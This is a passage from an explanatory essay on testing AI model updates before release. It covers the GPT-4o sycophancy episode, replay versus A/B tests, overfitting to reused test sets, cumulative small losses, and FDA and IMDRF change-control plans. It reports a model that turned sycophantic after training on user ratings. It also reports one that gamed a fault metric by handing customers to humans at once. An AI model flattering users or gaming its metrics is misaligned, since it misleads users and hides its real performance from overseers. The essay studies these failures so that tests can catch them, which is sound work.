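OpenAI then said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It added sycophancy to its release tests, promised to give testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, since it had expected this one to be minor and hadn't publicised it.

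Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the episode as evidence that OpenAI released the update too early. That seems right, but more of the same tests would not have helped much. A larger A/B test would have shown more precisely that users liked the model. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison on whatever the developer measures, and OpenAI measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. People may give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages them to quit their job on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

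The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. A model trained this way should get good ratings even if it has not become more useful.

A replay would also have missed the problem if its grader had checked only for a fixed list of faults that didn't include sycophancy. An open-ended audit of the new replies might have found it. The best chance of finding it was probably to follow up on the testers' unease. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, written a grader for what the examples had in common, and run both versions of the model on recorded conversations. That might have delayed the release by a few days.

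Hindsight may make the testers look more reliable than they are. OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o, and the post-mortem doesn't mention how often testers had doubts about versions that turned out fine. If testers complain about every update, a rule that any complaint blocks a release would block every release. A developer can check how reliable its testers are by recording each tester's verdict before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards, as it would with a replay forecast.

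### Tuning to the test

A well-designed release test can stop working over time, even if nobody changes it. One reason is that developers learn what passes.

Suppose the shop tries 20 new prompts on the same 10,000 recorded inputs, and all are exactly as good as the old one. Each comparison has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will look about 0.34 points better than the old one, and there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significantly better. The shop will have picked the prompt that best fits these inputs, and its advantage will disappear on new ones.

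For their last update, Jiang and colleagues trained four variants of V5 and ran them on the same 559 cases. The variants had 10, 11, 14 and 16 faulty conversations, and the team deployed the one with 11, which had the highest combined score. A difference of three conversations could easily be luck. The published rate of 1.97 percent is probably a little too low, because it comes from the same test the team used to choose the variant. The improvement over V4 doesn't depend on which variant they chose, because V4 had about 23 faulty conversations and the worst variant had 16.

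The remedy is to use fresh inputs for the final decision. Developers can replay the old set as often as they like while they work, then run the finished candidate once on conversations that nobody on the team has used. A company with steady traffic gets new conversations every day, so the team mainly has to leave some of them untouched until the final test. If the candidate fails and the team repairs it, they need another fresh sample for the next decision.

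Fresh inputs don't help if the team has tuned the candidate to the grader. If the grader scores confident-sounding answers as accurate, a candidate tuned to sound confident will get inflated scores on new conversations too. The team therefore needs to check the results against something it didn't use in development, such as another grader, human labels or the order database.

A single score makes this kind of tuning easier. Jiang and colleagues trained one model on pairs of good and bad replies, and only 1.88 percent of its conversations were faulty. It had learned to hand customers over to a human in its first message, which left it few chances to make a mistake. But it passed only 15.1 percent of the simulated cases, so the combined score revealed the problem. A team that looked only at faults would have preferred this model to the version that Meituan deployed.

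### Small losses that add up

Release tests can also fail when each one allows a small loss, because the losses add up. Suppose the shop's assistant solves 95 percent of problems, and the shop accepts any update that is less than 0.5 points worse than the model it replaces. If ten updates in a row are each 0.4 points worse, all ten pass, but the assistant then solves only 91 percent of problems. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. It can happen when researchers test each new drug against the last one approved, and each is slightly less effective than the one before. Medical algorithms that go through repeated updates and approvals face the same risk.

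The strictness of the test affects how quickly small losses add up. If the shop requires the whole confidence interval to stay within the margin, and the standard error is 0.18 points, an update that is really 0.4 points worse will pass only about 8 percent of the time. With a much larger replay and a standard error of 0.05 points, about half of such updates will pass. Passing them is correct, since the loss is within the margin, but the larger replay gives less protection against a series of such losses. The problem is worst when every update is made for the same reason, such as cutting costs. If some updates improve quality, they will offset some of the losses.

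The shop can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed reference model, such as the version it used at the start of the year. If it allows a total loss of one point from that version, the third of these updates will exceed the limit. Both models should answer the same recent inputs, because an old score for the reference model would reflect last year's questions. If the supplier has withdrawn the reference model, the shop can add up the differences from past comparisons, but the errors accumulate. The total of ten independent comparisons, each with a standard error of 0.18 points, has a standard error of 0.57 points.

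Meituan effectively had a fixed reference, because it compared all six versions with GPT-5.4 in live use. Its offline rule compares each version only with the previous one. That rule has no margin, so the combined score can't fall between versions, but one part of it can. The share of cases passed fell from 95.30 percent for V3 to 94.10 percent for V5, but a drop in faults offset this in the combined score. A team that cares about both measures should set a limit for each.

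### How regulators handle planned updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans to decide in advance which future changes a manufacturer may make to a medical device. A manufacturer with such a plan can update the AI in its device without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

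FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan when it reviews the device. The guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical regulators that includes the FDA, gives more detail about the evidence. For each change, the manufacturer names the data, performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. If the changed software doesn't meet them, the manufacturer must not introduce the change. The plan also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an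 update and, where appropriate, monitor it in real use.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays and plans to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. Its plan might require the new version to find at least 92 percent of fractures in images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate results for each type of scanner. Replaying stored X-rays with confirmed diagnoses could provide much of the evidence needed, for the same reasons it works for the insurer's letters.

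Several of the forum's recommendations also protect against a decaying release test. The manufacturer should assess changes both individually and together. Assessing them together might have shown OpenAI that changes which looked good separately made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated software must still meet the requirements that applied to the authorised version, but its performance can gradually decline to that minimum. If the X-ray software had to find 92 percent of fractures and found 96 percent when the regulator authorised it, it could lose four points over several updates and still meet the requirement. A manufacturer that wants to revise its plan will probably need a new authorisation, which makes it hard to loosen a limit after a disappointing result.

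The approach is less suited to general-purpose language models. A plan may cover only changes within the device's original purpose, and it must describe them specifically enough for the regulator to assess their safety. "Retrain on images from these scanners" is specific enough, but "switch to our supplier's next model" probably isn't, because nobody knows what else will change. According to FDA slides, the agency may impose special controls on devices that use generative AI, such as a plan for monitoring performance after the device goes on sale.

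### How far to rely on replay

The best argument for relying more on replay is that it covers far more conversations than a cautious live test. A canary release with 500 conversations a day would take more than a year to reach the 200,000 that a large replay can process before release. The replay is much more likely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, without a customer having to experience it first. OpenAI adds that a developer can extend this coverage by using more computing power, while a traditional test suite needs people to write more tests. A team that gets results in hours can also try more repairs before a deadline.

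However, replay's forecasts are occasionally far off, and OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The company still uses attacks by human testers and targeted tests to look for rare, severe harm. Live tests don't solve this problem, because a canary release is even less likely than replay to include such a fault, and if it does, a real person suffers the harm. This is a good reason to run targeted tests before release in addition to replay.

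A developer could also follow Schultzberg and Ottens and use replay only to reject candidates. Suppose 15 of 100 candidates would improve the product, which is in line with the success rates they cite. If replay rejects 80 percent of the other 85 and wrongly rejects 20 percent of the good ones, 12 good candidates and 17 others remain. The developer then runs 29 A/B tests instead of 100, but loses three good candidates.

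If the team released all 29 candidates on the replay results alone, more than half of the releases would fail to improve the product. That may be acceptable for a change to the order of search results, because most of these failures would do little harm and the team could reverse them. It would not be acceptable for an assistant that advises people in distress. Skipping the live test wouldn't spare those users the risk, because all of them would get the candidate at once, without a comparison group that could show whether it was doing harm.
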